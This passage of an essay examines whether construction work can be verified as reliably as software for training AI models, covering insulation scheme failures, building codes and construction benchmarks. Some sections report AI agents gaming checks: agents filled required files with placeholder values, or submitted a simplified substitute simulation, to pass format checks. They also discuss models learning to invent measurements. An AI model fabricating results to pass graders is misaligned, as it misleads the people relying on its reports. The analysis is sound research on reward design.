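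The real penalty could be higher, because certification bodies suspended 38 installers in early 2025. It could also be zero if the company closes. By the end of August 2025, 27 of the 194 registered businesses with repairs outstanding had left the register. TrustMark warned that some directors might close their companies and start new ones to avoid the bill.

Software tests avoid this problem because a developer can run them on every attempt. A coding model may still learn to pass the tests without doing the task correctly, as the lookup-table compiler did, but its work doesn't have to go untested 97% of the time.

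### Repairs

Repairs to internal insulation should mostly cost between £250 and £6,000. In the worst case that TrustMark had seen, damp, mould and rot had raised the bill above £250,000. The government had no estimate of the total. Repairing the 22,800 or so homes with faulty external insulation, at the usual £5,000 to £18,000 each, would cost between £114 million and £410 million, not counting any damage to the houses themselves. Installers are liable for all these costs. If an installer has closed, a 25-year guarantee should cover up to £20,000 per home.

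By mid-September 2025, installers had fully repaired 2,934 homes. This was 47% of the homes in which audits had found major faults, but less than a tenth of the estimated total. The Public Accounts Committee called for an investigation into fraud and described the government's response as "not credible", in conclusions republished by IHBC, the professional body for building conservation.

McCluskey (2026) reported in *Energy Company Obligation*, a minister's written answer from June, that the government was offering an audit to every household with external insulation from the two schemes. Since January, officials had contacted more than 9,000 properties and auditors had inspected more than 3,000, or roughly 600 a month. At that rate, inspecting 23,000 homes would take more than three years, although earlier audits had already covered several thousand. Over half of the problems found so far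 had been fixed.

Later that month, the department's most senior civil servant told MPs in a letter that new wall insulation under the two schemes had virtually stopped (Brearley, 2026, *PAC report on energy efficiency installations*). The Serious Fraud Office had announced an investigation into three companies. Ministers also committed to a register of approved installers (Construction Enquirer, 2026, *Approved installer register to tackle home insulation scandal*).

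### Whether incentives explain the failure

A rival explanation is that the walls were easy enough to check, but the people involved had little reason to check them. *Why privatised delivery models cannot deliver quality retrofit*, from the British energy demand research centre EDRC, argues that subsidising private contractors who gain by cutting costs makes widespread failure almost inevitable. The energy suppliers that paid for the work had no specific duty to ensure it was good, and only had to confirm that a TrustMark-registered business had done it.

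The best evidence for this explanation comes from two other schemes, the Social Housing Decarbonisation Fund and the Home Upgrade Grant. They pay for similar work under the same TrustMark system, but with government money that goes through councils and housing associations. DESNZ commissioned comparable audits of recent phases of both, and the audits found major faults in 12% of external wall insulation and 10% of internal wall insulation.

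The sample included only 188 wall installations of both kinds. But even if only 50 were external, the true rate for external insulation would probably be below 25%, so the gap between 12% and 98% is far too large to be chance. Installers can evidently insulate the outside of a house without a major fault most of the time, and the 98% rate reflects those two schemes more than the difficulty of the job.

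The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incentives, because other things differed too. The government-funded schemes had an agent to oversee them, and their installers may have been better qualified. A housing association also has a reason to check the work closely, because it owns the building and will have to deal with any damp.

Incentives also don't explain why external insulation did so much worse than internal insulation within the same two schemes. The payment rules and quality system were the same for both, and the audit rates differed only slightly. External insulation has to fit around roofs, sills, pipes and gutters, and keep out rain at every join. Matt Gantley, who heads the body that accredits the certification bodies, told MPs that an analysis by the consultancy AtkinsRéalis attributed most of the faulty installations to poor design. If so, some installers may have correctly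 followed a faulty design.

The schemes also shared a weakness with reward models: people could raise a predicted score without improving what it was supposed to predict. The price an installer could charge depended on how much the work was expected to cut the household's energy bills. An assessor calculated that saving from information about the house, without waiting for the actual bills. TrustMark estimated that businesses had falsified claims for between 5,600 and 16,500 homes, which Ofgem valued at £56 million to £165 million.

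The cost of site visits and the bad incentives probably made each other worse. Because independent visits are expensive, the schemes relied on paperwork from people who were involved in the project and often paid by the installer. Cheaper visits would have made it easier to avoid relying on those people. The two government-funded schemes show that better oversight can prevent most of the faults even when visits are expensive.

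### Tests that give a number

Tradespeople can check some building work with instruments instead of relying on a surveyor's opinion. The instruments give a reading in minutes, and two competent testers should get nearly the same one.

| Test | How it works | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe pressure test | The plumber seals the pipes, fills them with water or air and watches the gauge or water level | Leaks under the test pressure | Bad slopes, wrong pipe sizes, and joints that fail later |
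| Airtightness test | A fan in an outside door holds a fixed pressure difference while a gauge reads the airflow | Total air leakage through the building | Whether there is enough ventilation, and whether rain gets in |
| Insulation resistance test | The electrician disconnects the supply and applies a test voltage between the wires | Damaged or damp insulation on the cables | Loose connections, and cables too thin for their load |
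| Safety-switch test | A tester leaks a small current on purpose and times the cut-off | Whether the switch cuts the power fast enough | Faults that don't leak current, such as an overheating joint |

The airtightness test is closest to what a training program needs. The usual pressure difference is 50 pascals, and one common way to express the result is the number of times per hour that the leaking air would replace all the air in the home:

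air changes per hour = airflow through the fan / volume of the home.

If a home has a volume of 250 cubic metres and the fan has to move 1,500 cubic metres an hour to hold the pressure, the result is 6 air changes an hour. If an installer then seals the gaps around the pipes and the airflow falls to 1,000, the result is 4. This is the graded reward Wei wanted, since it measures how much the change helped. The installer could also try several ways of sealing the same house in an afternoon. A bridge rating with a standard deviation of one point gives much less information about a small improvement.

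The airtightness result can also be consistently misleading. Testers normally close or seal the vents and extractor fans first, to measure only accidental gaps, so a home with no working ventilation can score as well as one with excellent ventilation. According to INCA, ventilation problems make up about 38% of the recorded faults in internal insulation. A robot rewarded only for airtightness would learn to seal the house and would have no reason to fit a fan, which would probably cause condensation and mould. The robot's developer would have to add a second measurement, such as the airflow through each fan, which a handheld meter can read in seconds.

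Electrical tests have a similar gap. Thermal insulation packed around a cable traps heat, which lowers the current the cable can safely carry. The resistance reading may still be perfect, because the test doesn't run an electric shower's current through the cable for half an hour. An electrician has to know where the cable runs and calculate its safe current, which is hard to verify once the wall is closed.

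A pipe joint that passes its pressure test may still loosen later as the pipe repeatedly heats and cools. But the test catches most bad joints, and if someone independent reads the gauge, the result doesn't depend on who is paying the plumber. Checking a plumber's joints for leaks may well be easier than verifying a programmer's work.

Most of the faults in the external insulation, such as a badly finished windowsill or a loose cable on the outside of a wall, would not have changed the readings for water pressure, air leakage or electrical resistance. An infrared camera can show within minutes where heat is escaping, but only if the house is warmer than the air outside, and somebody still has to interpret the picture.

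Measuring how much heat a wall loses takes longer. The usual method is to fix sensors to the wall and record heat flow and temperatures for several days, because the wall stores heat and a single reading depends too much on recent weather. The insulation schemes were meant to reduce heat loss, but the National Audit Office could not say how much the faults had reduced the expected savings.

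## Why the right answer under building rules changes with place

A new house stair with steps eight inches high is legal in Philadelphia but illegal in Seattle. Programmers seldom have this problem because a programming language has the same rules in every city. To reward a model for correct building work, an AI developer has to know whose rules apply, on what date, and how the local official interprets them.

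### From a model code to a building site

Most American rules for houses begin as a model code, which has no legal force until a government adopts it. The International Code Council publishes one, the International Residential Code, and revises it every three years. The *2021 Seattle Residential Code* is an amended version of it.

States choose which edition of the building codes to adopt and how much of it. In Pennsylvania, a review council votes on each new edition chapter by chapter, and a regulation follows. When the council adopted the 2015 codes, it voted to keep the state's own exceptions for stairs, according to the Pennsylvania Bulletin. *Regulation #12-125*, from the state's regulatory review commission (IRRC), records the October 2025 approval of a rule adopting nearly all of the 2021 codes, so builders in Pennsylvania started using the 2021 edition in 2026.

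Local amendments can loosen or tighten a model building code. The model code requires sprinklers in every new one- or two-family house, but Seattle's version deletes that rule. The model code requires a carbon monoxide alarm in a new house only if the house has a fuel-burning appliance or an attached garage. Seattle's version deletes those conditions, so every new house there needs an alarm.

An official then applies the text to a particular building. Greene Township's *PA UCC Rules Exclusions for Building Code* (2024) reproduces Pennsylvania's definitions, under which the state certifies officials to review plans, inspect construction or enforce the code, and a local board hears appeals against their decisions. *PA Uniform Construction Code (UCC)*, from PHRC, a housing research centre at Penn State, reports that over 90% of the state's 2,562 municipalities enforce the code themselves. The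 same text therefore has to be interpreted in more than 2,300 municipalities, although many of them hire private agencies and some presumably share one.

It can be hard to find out even whether a job needs a permit. *Seattle software engineer turned general contractor built an AI guide* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a website that covers 457 permit rules from 80 jurisdictions in just three counties around Seattle and links each rule to the local government's exact wording.

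### One stair in two cities

Suppose a carpenter has to build a straight stair between two floors 104 inches apart. The riser is the height of each step and the tread is its depth. The stair has one fewer tread than it has risers, because the upper floor serves as the last step. The limits below come from Seattle's code and from *The Philadelphia Code* as it stood in November 2025.

| | Seattle | Philadelphia |
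|---|---|---|
| Highest riser allowed | 7¾ inches | 8¼ inches |
| Shallowest tread allowed | 10 inches | 9 inches |
| Fewest risers for this stair | 14, each 7.43 inches | 13, each 8 inches |
| Shortest stair | 13 treads, 130 inches | 12 treads, 108 inches |
| Largest difference between risers in one flight | ⅜ inch | ⅜ inch |

The Philadelphia stair takes up 22 inches less floor, which could make room for a cupboard in a narrow house. In Seattle, it would break the limits on both risers and treads.

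Seattle kept the model code's limits on stair treads and risers, and the City of Boise (2022) gives builders in Idaho the same limits. Pennsylvania's limits come from a 2004 state law, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Labor and Industry's *UCC Codes*, and Philadelphia's code replaces the model section on treads and risers with the state's numbers. Because a law sets Pennsylvania's limits, a new edition of the model code probably won't change them by itself.

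The Pennsylvania texts differ slightly on the nosing, the front edge of a tread that overhangs the step below. The state department says that a stair with solid risers must have a one-inch nosing. Under Philadelphia's code, treads on such a stair "may" project by up to an inch and a half. A stair with no nosing seems to satisfy the city's wording but not the state's, so the carpenter would have to ask an official.

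### What a label has to record

To train a model on stair drawings, a developer needs labels showing which ones are correct. If the developer collects equal numbers of labels from the two cities and leaves out the place, an eight-inch riser will be labeled correct half the time and incorrect half the time, and the model could do no better than guess. Including the place in the question solves this, but a thousand labels spread across 80 jurisdictions is only about 12 each. The developer can still pool labels for rules that nobody has amended, such as the ⅜-inch limit on uneven risers, after checking which rules those are.

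The right answer also depends on the date. According to Manheim Township's *2021 Code Reference Changes per PA Department of Labor and Industry*, the 2021 codes took effect on 1 January 2026, but an owner with an earlier design contract could still use the 2018 codes by applying before July. So two neighbours could have submitted identical drawings on the same day in March and been judged under different editions. Seattle normally applies the law in force on the day it receives a complete application. Courts can change the rules too. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Uniform Construction Code (UCC)*, a state court blocked the 2021 accessibility rules in October 2022, and builders had to go back to the 2018 ones.

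An expert who is qualified in one place can mislabel work in another. Suppose an inspector from Philadelphia applies that city's rules to Seattle drawings out of habit and passes every eight-inch riser, though Seattle doesn't allow them. A model could easily learn to exploit this consistent error, because steeper stairs leave more floor for everything else the client wants. An inspector from Seattle who made the same mistake with Philadelphia drawings would reject some legal stairs. That does less harm, since the model would learn to draw a gentler stair that is legal in both cities.

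A developer could deliberately train on the strictest version of every limit. A stair with 7.43-inch risers, ten-inch treads and a one-inch nosing satisfies all the limits mentioned here. But it needs 130 inches of floor, and an owner in Philadelphia with only 110 inches would get the wrong answer that no legal stair fits.

Software also has versions, and code written for one version of a language may fail under the next. But a container preserves the exact version, so the same tests should give the same result in either city. Programs also have to obey local law. The subscription service with the date bug might have to warn customers before renewing in one state but not in another, and no compiler can check that. For that, the programmer needs a lawyer who knows the local law, much as the carpenter needs the official.

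### Turning rules into programs

When building rules differ between places only in their numbers, a program can handle the difference easily. The same stair check works in both cities if somebody fills in the right limits. Alnuzha and Bloch (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review*, built a system that lets a designer change the limit in a stored rule without rewriting the rest of the check.

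Researchers call this automated compliance checking. It works on a building information model, a digital description in which every stair, wall and door is an object with properties. *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026) describes the usual four steps, which for the stair would be as follows.

1. Translate "not more than 7¾ inches" into a test that a computer can run.
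2. Prepare the building model by adding anything the test needs that is only implied, such as which floor the stair starts from.
3. Run the test on every riser.
4. Report the ones that fail.

Fuchs and colleagues tried to get a language model to write the checks for 16 rules. They gave an AI agent based on the model GLM-4.7 the wording of each rule and the correct answers for four buildings. The agent wrote a program, ran it and revised it for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then tried the program on four more buildings, and a second agent suggested what might be wrong with it. They told the second agent not to reveal the answers, because the first could have copied the list of faulty objects into its program. The final test used four buildings that neither agent had seen.

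The correct answers came from Solibri, a commercial checking program, which acted as a strong verifier by giving a definite pass or fail for each object. The researchers measured agreement with Solibri by the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged objects that are really faulty) with recall R (the share of faulty objects that the program flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the final test, the riser program found all three faulty objects but also flagged seven sound ones. Its precision was 0.30 (3/10) and its recall was 1, so its F1 was 0.46. The table gives the average for each class of rule.

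| Class | What the check needs | Example | Average F1 on new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values stored in the building model | Riser height | 0.38 |
| 2 | Values worked out from others, or relations between objects | Each door is on the same floor as its wall | 0.57 |
| 3 | Extra shapes that the building model doesn't contain | Enough clear space on both sides of a door | 0.21 |

The overall average was 0.55 on the first four buildings and 0.40 on the new ones. Three of the class 2 checks, including the one for doors and walls, made no mistakes on the new buildings, but four of the six class 3 checks scored zero. The agent often replaced complicated shapes with simple boxes, which could work on the buildings it had practised on and fail on others. It did well at fitting a wheelchair's turning circle into a room, a calculation that is the same in any building.

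Differences in how designers had recorded values caused errors in the class 1 programs, even though reading a stored value should be the easiest task. One program failed because a building model stored the thickness of its floor slabs under the German word "Dicke". In another case, a stair's recorded riser height was 55 centimetres, although its highest riser was 18. The class averages are uncertain because class 1 had only three rules and some rules had only one or two faulty objects in the new buildings.

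The slab program matched Solibri on every building until the final test, where it scored zero. This is the same low-coverage fault found in the software audits. Fuchs and colleagues expect a larger and more varied set of buildings to help. They chose GLM-4.7 partly for its price, and stronger models may do better. Writing all 16 programs took less than seven hours of computing. Once written, the programs run without a language model and give the same result each time they check the same building.

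### Code that runs and gives the wrong verdict

Alnuzha and Bloch had a language model write programs to check four building rules, five times each, and compared the programs' verdicts with their own. All ten attempts at the two simple rules, on beam proportions and door width, succeeded. Three of the five attempts to check that bathroom doors open outwards succeeded, but only one of the five attempts to check that those doors don't hit furniture or plumbing fixtures did. Five of the six failures were programs that ran normally but gave wrong verdicts, so a developer who rewarded code merely for running would have rewarded them too.

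People had to confirm each new check before the system stored it, so Alnuzha and Bloch suggest adding deliberate violations to a test building to see whether the check finds them. A plumber could do this without reading any code. Once stored, the checks gave correct results on a different building. The 2025 experiment with five rules, mentioned in the first section, needed more human help. According to Fuchs and colleagues, people had to give hints for particular rules and transfer the scripts to the design software by hand.

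Many rules have no number to check. Shi, Solihin and Yeoh (2025), in *Fine-tuning a large language model for automated code compliance of building regulations*, trained a model on 656 pairs of rules and scripts from a real project in Singapore. About 41% of the rules were descriptive, such as a requirement that a space "shall be ventilated". The model did about equally well on descriptive and numerical rules, but the score was based on how closely its scripts resembled the experts' scripts, not on running them. A stair script with a limit of 8¼ inches looks almost identical to one with 7¾, so this kind of score can't show whether the check is right for Seattle.

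Language models can also judge a design directly. *An Agentic AI System for Roof Design Compliance* (Nawari and Lawal, 2026) tested four models on 60 decisions about roofs under Florida's code. The correct answer was "compliant" for 15 and "requires review" for 45. GPT-5.4 scored 97%, GPT-5 scored 91.7% and the small model GPT-4.1 nano scored 78.3%.

The last figure overstates the small model's ability, because answering "requires review" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4.1 nano passed 2 of the 15 compliant items and none of the other 45, so t is 0.13, f is zero and the gap is 0.13. GPT-5 passed all 15 compliant items and wrongly passed 5 of the other 45, for a gap of 0.89. By the square rule, a developer would need almost 50 times as many verdicts from GPT-4.1 nano as from GPT-5 to get the same information.

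GPT-5's five errors all concerned sheathing, the boards under the roof covering, and each time it cleared work that needed a second look. Random errors probably wouldn't follow this pattern, and a model trained on those verdicts might learn to neglect sheathing. The trial covered one state's rules. Nawari and Lawal also tested the reading of drawings separately, so the scores don't measure how well a complete system would work from a builder's plans.

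### AI in the permit office

From March to October 2025, Seattle tested an AI tool called CivCheck on real permit applications for houses and other small residential buildings, according to the city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. CivCheck uses AI to extract information from the drawings and forms, then applies fixed rules to it. The city wants applicants to correct their mistakes before staff see the application.

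For the first stage, which checks whether an application is complete, the city ran CivCheck on 29 past applications. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting them. CivCheck was set up to look for 55 of these and found 48, which is 87% of the 55 and 53% of all 90.

CivCheck also flagged a missing land survey in four cases where staff had not asked for one. The written rules normally required a survey, but staff had used their discretion. One site had steep slopes, which usually make a survey necessary, but the work was entirely inside an existing basement, and staff waived the survey after consulting the city's slope specialists. A grader that applied only the written rules would have marked that application incomplete, even though the official's decision had made it complete.

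The second stage checks the design itself. CivCheck made 1,262 checks on 57 applications, against 67 requirements that included stair dimensions and the space around toilets. Its results matched the reviewers' final decisions 91.7% of the time. In 6.4% of the checks, or about 81, it passed something that needed correction, and in 1.9% it flagged something that was fine. The 81 misses are more serious if few corrections were needed. CivCheck missed about one in eight if half the checks should have led to a correction, but about a third if only a fifth should have.

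CivCheck's staff also adjusted the tool during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations. That is sensible for a tool that will serve one city, but the score partly reflects this tuning to Seattle, and another city would have to repeat some of the work.

The trial also showed that people must settle what the rules mean before a program can apply them. City staff sometimes found it hard to define which projects needed which documents. The city recommended a larger trial of the completeness checks only. It estimates that the checks used in the pilot would cut the median time to pass the first stage from 54.5 days to 29, and that automating every check would cut it to 8. Both estimates assume applicants correct everything the tool finds.

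Other places are trying similar tools. After the Palisades fire, Los Angeles began using eCheck, made by Archistar, on plans for rebuilding houses. It covers stairways and the space around showers, but according to Los Angeles County (2026) it can't yet check structural, plumbing or electrical plans. County planners still review its reports. LADBS, the city's building department, announced in its *Jul 2026 Newsletter* (2026) that it would soon invite bids for an AI assistant to help with early plan checks. Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits* reported in November that Everett, north of Seattle, was expanding its own trial.

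### Permit records as training data

Building rules may make some of this work easier to grade than ordinary office work. Each of the 67 requirements in Seattle's trial cites a section of a code, whereas nobody publishes a legal standard for a good marketing plan. Permit offices also keep records of experts applying those sections. A typical small housing project in Seattle goes through 3.7 rounds of plan review, which can leave several rejected drawings, letters explaining what was wrong, and a final approved version. These records are much like the pull requests that developers turn into coding tasks. Seattle's staff described their years of correction letters as an "underused dataset", and the public can request the plans for the kinds of houses in the trial.

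Los Angeles has already invited owners, architects and builders to submit their plans to help train Archistar's model, according to *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding* from the Mayor's Office.

The argument is convincing for drawings, and a developer could probably train a useful plan checker for one city from that city's records. Combining records from many cities would bring back the problem that the right answer depends on place and date. The labels are also incomplete. A correction letter lists only what a reviewer noticed, so a drawing without a comment may still contain a mistake. If staff waived a requirement after a phone call, the file may not record the reason.

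Some corrections concern missing information rather than bad design. In a sample of Seattle applications, one of the most common zoning corrections was for a missing tree measurement. A model rewarded for getting drawings approved could learn to make up a plausible number, and a reviewer at a desk could not tell whether anyone had measured the tree.

### The drawing and the finished stair

Approving a drawing and approving the work are separate decisions. Pennsylvania's definitions list plan review and inspection as different tasks, and an official who has approved the drawing of a stair still has to inspect the built stair.

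Suppose the Seattle carpenter follows an approved drawing with 14 equal risers of 7.43 inches. A flooring contractor then covers the lower floor with three-quarter-inch oak boards that the drawing didn't show. The bottom riser shrinks to 6.68 inches while the others stay the same. The difference is twice the ⅜ inch that Seattle allows, and Philadelphia would reject the stair too. A program that checked the drawing would still pass the stair, but an inspector could find the fault with a tape measure in under a minute.

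## Benchmarks built from construction drawings and building engineering

Software can inspect a drawing of a stair, though not the stair itself, so researchers have built benchmarks from drawings, digital building models and engineering calculations. The results help show how far construction work can be checked in the way software is.

### Planting an error to get an answer key

Nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a real set of construction drawings. If an AI agent reports twelve, an engineer has to check each one and still can't tell how many the agent missed. Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AEC-Bench* by planting mistakes themselves.

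Suppose a bathroom plan refers the builder to detail 4 on sheet P-501 for the shower floor. An expert changes the reference to P-510, a sheet that doesn't exist, and records what is wrong, where it is and what the text should say. A program can then compare any agent's report with that record almost instantly. The expert creates this fault, whereas a SWE-bench task starts from one that a programmer found and fixed.

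The benchmark has 196 tasks in nine families and uses documents from public-sector projects. Experts planted errors such as broken references, swapped values in the specification (the written requirements that accompany the drawings) and callouts with the wrong text. A callout is a note with a line leading to the part of the drawing it describes. The researchers compared each page pixel by pixel before and after the edit to confirm that the change looked natural. Two of the 14 callout tasks contain no error, so an agent that always reports one should fail them.

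An answer key of this kind covers only the errors that experts planted. Real drawings probably contain other mistakes that nobody has noticed, and an agent that reports one could lose marks for it (a false fail). Mankodiya and colleagues also acknowledge that planted errors may not reflect the variety found in real drawings. A high score would show that an agent finds the kinds of errors experts thought to plant.

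Planting defects also works for physical building work, but it takes much more labor and material. A tester could puncture a shower liner to see whether an inspector finds the hole, but somebody would have to lay the liner first and replace it afterwards.

### Which drawing tasks the agents could do

Mankodiya and colleagues gave each task once to each of four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The models worked first with ordinary command-line tools for reading documents, and then with extra tools that extract a drawing's text, layout and cross-references. The table shows the four models' average score out of 100.

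| Task | Number of tasks | Ordinary tools | With drawing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a technical question about a detail | 14 | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Find the right file, sheet and detail | 12 | 75.0 | 93.8 |
| Find conflicts between specification and drawings | 16 | 38.5 | 59.3 |
| Review a contractor's proposed products | 36 | 12.6 | 19.5 |
| Compare the sheet index with the sheets | 14 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
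| Check callouts against what they point to | 14 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Find every reference to a given detail | 24 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| Check the titles of details | 15 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Find broken references | 51 | 74.6 | 71.6 |

The drawing tools helped most when the main difficulty was finding the right page. All four models improved on technical questions, by an average of 32 points. Three of the four researchers work for Nomic, the company that makes the tools, so they had an interest in finding a large gain. The researchers have published the tasks and scoring code, so others can repeat the test.

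The tools made little difference on the more visual tasks. Mankodiya and colleagues report small average losses on four tasks, including 3.6 points on callouts and 2.4 on broken references, but their scores by model give an average gain of 3.6 points on callouts and an average loss of 3.0 on broken references. With 14 callout tasks and four models, 3.6 points is two answers out of 56, so a change of that size in either direction could easily be chance.

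The agents averaged 5% on the ten callout tasks that required following the line to the thing it pointed to. They nearly always caught the error in the two callout tasks where the wording alone revealed it. They had access to the images, and the OpenAI agents converted pages to pictures in 96% of runs, but this didn't help them on the visual tasks. In 77% of all runs, the agents extracted the plain text, which discards the layout, treating drawings much as they would treat source code. The strongest models in the test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, have since had several successors, so current agents may well do better.

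Models scored lowest on reviewing submittals, the product data that a contractor sends for approval. None scored above 23.1 with either set of tools. The agents reported too many problems, and deciding which ones matter takes professional judgement, so a qualified reviewer might also disagree with the answer key. Most of the scoring programs check for particular keywords or a fixed output format, which works much better for confirming that an agent found a broken reference than for grading its opinion on whether a pump is acceptable.

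### Finished projects as tasks

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on jobs that engineers had already completed. Each contributor supplied the original request, the input files, the finished result and the number of hours the job took. Five of the pilot's eight tasks involve operating and controlling building systems, such as shifting a building's electricity use to another time of day. The other three are modelling a heat pump, predicting how many people will be in a building and collecting weather data.

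Six models attempted the tasks at three levels of reasoning effort and with up to three versions of each request, for a total of 414 runs costing about $253. With a clear request, the agents averaged 78 out of 100 and the engineers 84. An agent's run took nine minutes and cost $0.58 on average, while the engineers reported between 8 and 160 working hours per task.

The six-point gap is weaker evidence about engineering skill than it seems. The engineers scored 27 and 56 on two tasks because the pass marks had been set close to their results. On the other six they must have averaged about 98. The engineers also succeeded on every task, compared with 79% of agent runs, but a task entered the benchmark only if the engineer's result passed. The time comparison also favours the agents, because they received an already defined problem and a folder of prepared inputs.

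One task shows an advantage of scoring against measurements. When the agents received the engineer's method for modelling the heat pump, 15 of 18 runs followed it and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven runs that examined the errors at each outdoor temperature found an operating mode the engineer had missed, and scored 99.5 or more. A grader who only compared the agents' methods with the engineer's might have marked those runs down. Across all eight tasks, adding the engineers' advice lowered the average score from 77 to 74.

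### The price of a checkable request

The wording of the request mattered far more than the advice. On the seven tasks that had both versions, the average score rose from 27 with the engineer's first request to 75 with a structured one, and the success rate rose from 5% to 76%. To produce the structured version, a language model questioned the engineer about the goal, the inputs, the software, the settings needed to repeat the work, the files to deliver, the scoring, and the rules for trying again. This took a median of 16 rounds and 65 minutes. Questions about scoring were the most common, at 30% of the total.

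Of the 120 failed runs on first requests, an AI grader attributed 101 to unclear requirements. In most of these, the agent had done reasonable engineering but delivered it in a form that the scoring program couldn't check, such as one combined file when the program required seven daily ones. In the weather task, all nine runs by Claude models fetched the correct data but failed because the request hadn't mentioned columns for the coordinates. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks also found underspecified prompts. A colleague would probably have accepted the weather file or asked for the missing columns, so part of the rise from 27 to 75 comes from meeting the scoring program's requirements rather than from better engineering.

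The time spent on the specification is a preparation cost, the F in the earlier formula F + n·c. At an assumed $100 an hour, 65 minutes of an engineer's time costs about $108, about the same as 190 agent runs. Spread over a thousand attempts, that adds 11 cents to each. But seven of the eight tasks came from people who described themselves as builders of AI agents, and other engineers might need longer. The 65 minutes also excludes the time spent on the original project, which supplied the result used to test the scoring.

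Larger jobs cost much more to specify. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of 85 tasks in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. Engineers earned an average of $4,663 for each task they wrote from scratch, and $3,157 for each one they checked and made harder after an AI agent had built it. Both figures are above the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted. At $4,663 each, the 625 tasks in the earlier cost comparison would cost $2.9 million to prepare. That is about 18 times the cost at Fu and colleagues' price for automatically built software environments, but an eighth of the cost of the shower floors.

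### Files that only look finished

Format checks can give agents credit for work they haven't done. In the weather task, a configuration error left the OpenAI agents without a network connection, so they couldn't reach the weather service. In nine runs, they filled the required files with placeholder values, passed the format checks and scored 50 out of 100. In eight runs of another task, agents submitted results from a simplified substitute for the required simulation, with a placeholder in place of the simulation model. Claude agents given the same task searched the machine, found a working copy of the simulator and scored 100.

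These runs were tests, and no model was trained on them, but the group-relative formula shows how such scores would affect training. Suppose eight attempts have no network connection. Two invent the weather and score 50, while six honestly report the problem and score zero. The two that invented the weather each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58, the same as if the two had correctly fixed the date bug and the six had failed.

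Jiang, Qi and colleagues had an AI model write each scoring program, and accepted the program only if it passed the engineer's own result. This check can catch a program that fails correct work, but not one that also passes incorrect work. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a better test in *EngiWorld*, which has 1,301 tasks in 26 engineering programs. They used planted errors to test the checker, not just the agent, by running their verifiers on deliberately flawed solutions as well as reference solutions and other valid ones, to confirm that the verifiers rejected the flaws.

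A check on one stage of a job can also overstate how well an agent does the whole job. *StructureClaw* (2026) reports that agents with generic tools passed the check on the structural model file in 87.0% of cases but completed the whole job in only 22.0%.

### Physics as the verifier

An answer key works for finding a broken reference in a drawing because there is only one correct answer. A structural engineer can design the same building in many sound ways, so a design that differs from the key may still be good. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored designs by simulation. Its benchmark had 101 tasks, 13 of them structural. The best model at the time passed 34% of all tasks.

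Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, apply the idea to 3,577 buildings under six families of building codes. An agent proposes the column size, the walls and the layout of the core. A physics engine, a program that calculates how the frame responds to gravity, wind and earthquakes, then compares each result with the code. For a rule that sets a maximum, the margin is

(limit − calculated value) / limit.

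If the building code allows a storey to sway by 20 mm, the margin is 0.10 when the engine calculates 18 mm of sway and −0.15 when it calculates 23 mm. A design passes when its smallest margin is zero or more, so a large reserve of strength in one place can't make up for a failure in another. The agent learns which rules the design broke and revises the design.

The researchers then replaced the engine with a language model that saw the design and the limits but no simulation results. This judge accepted 49.4% of the designs, but only 20.6% of all designs were both accepted and sound, so 58% of its acceptances were false passes. With a stronger judge, the false-pass share was still 57%. When the physics engine did the checking, 77.8% of the designs passed and all of those met the rules it checked, so access to the calculation mattered much more than the judge's ability.

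But a design can pass the engine's checks and still break rules the engine doesn't check. In the most successful set of runs, 91% of designs passed the checks that guided the agent, but only 36% also passed further wind and earthquake simulations and a rule about the proportions of beams. The agent's procedure thickened the columns before trying another layout, and thick columns leave beams that are too short for their depth. When the researchers built the beam rule into the design process, the share passing the original checks fell to 62%, while the share passing everything rose to 45%. *SpecBench* found a similar gap between results on visible and hidden tests of code.

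The extra simulations use the same physical model as the first ones, so a mistake in that model could affect both. Jiang, Luo and colleagues say that a pass shows a building meets the listed rules under the stated analyses, but does not certify that it is safe.

A structure can also satisfy the rules without being what the client wanted. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are Vision-Language Models from Constructing the Real World?*, showed models pictures of timber-framed houses and asked them to design the frames. When the pictures showed the bare frame, 79% of GPT-5's designs passed a fixed set of structural tests, but only 3.5% both passed and closely resembled the target. Models often ignored the picture and produced a generic, safe frame.

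### Editing a building model

Engineers and architects spend much of their time changing existing designs. *BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 324 such edits to building information models. To move a window, for example, an agent also has to move the opening in the wall, or the building model will contain a window in solid brick and a hole beside it.

People made the correct version of every edit by hand, and a program compares it with the agent's version on three measures: the shape and position of the changed objects, their types and properties, and their connections to other objects. One comparison takes a minute or two on an ordinary desktop computer, and the whole benchmark takes under two hours. The program scores only the changes, because otherwise an agent could score well by changing nothing in a large building.

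The best model averaged 49.5%, but no model scored at least 98% on all three measures for more than 3.4% of the edits. The best result for shape and position alone was 41%. An edit can therefore look correct on screen even though a door isn't attached to any wall, and a program that uses the file to count doors or trace escape routes could give a wrong answer.

The benchmark itself may have caused some of the failures. Each task has only one correct version, so the program can penalise a valid alternative when the instruction is ambiguous. The agents could also run code only 20 times per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached that limit in 46% of its runs. The benchmark appeared in June 2026 and all seven models date from then or earlier, so the scores are better evidence of how difficult the checks are than of what agents can do now.

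### Which jobs got in

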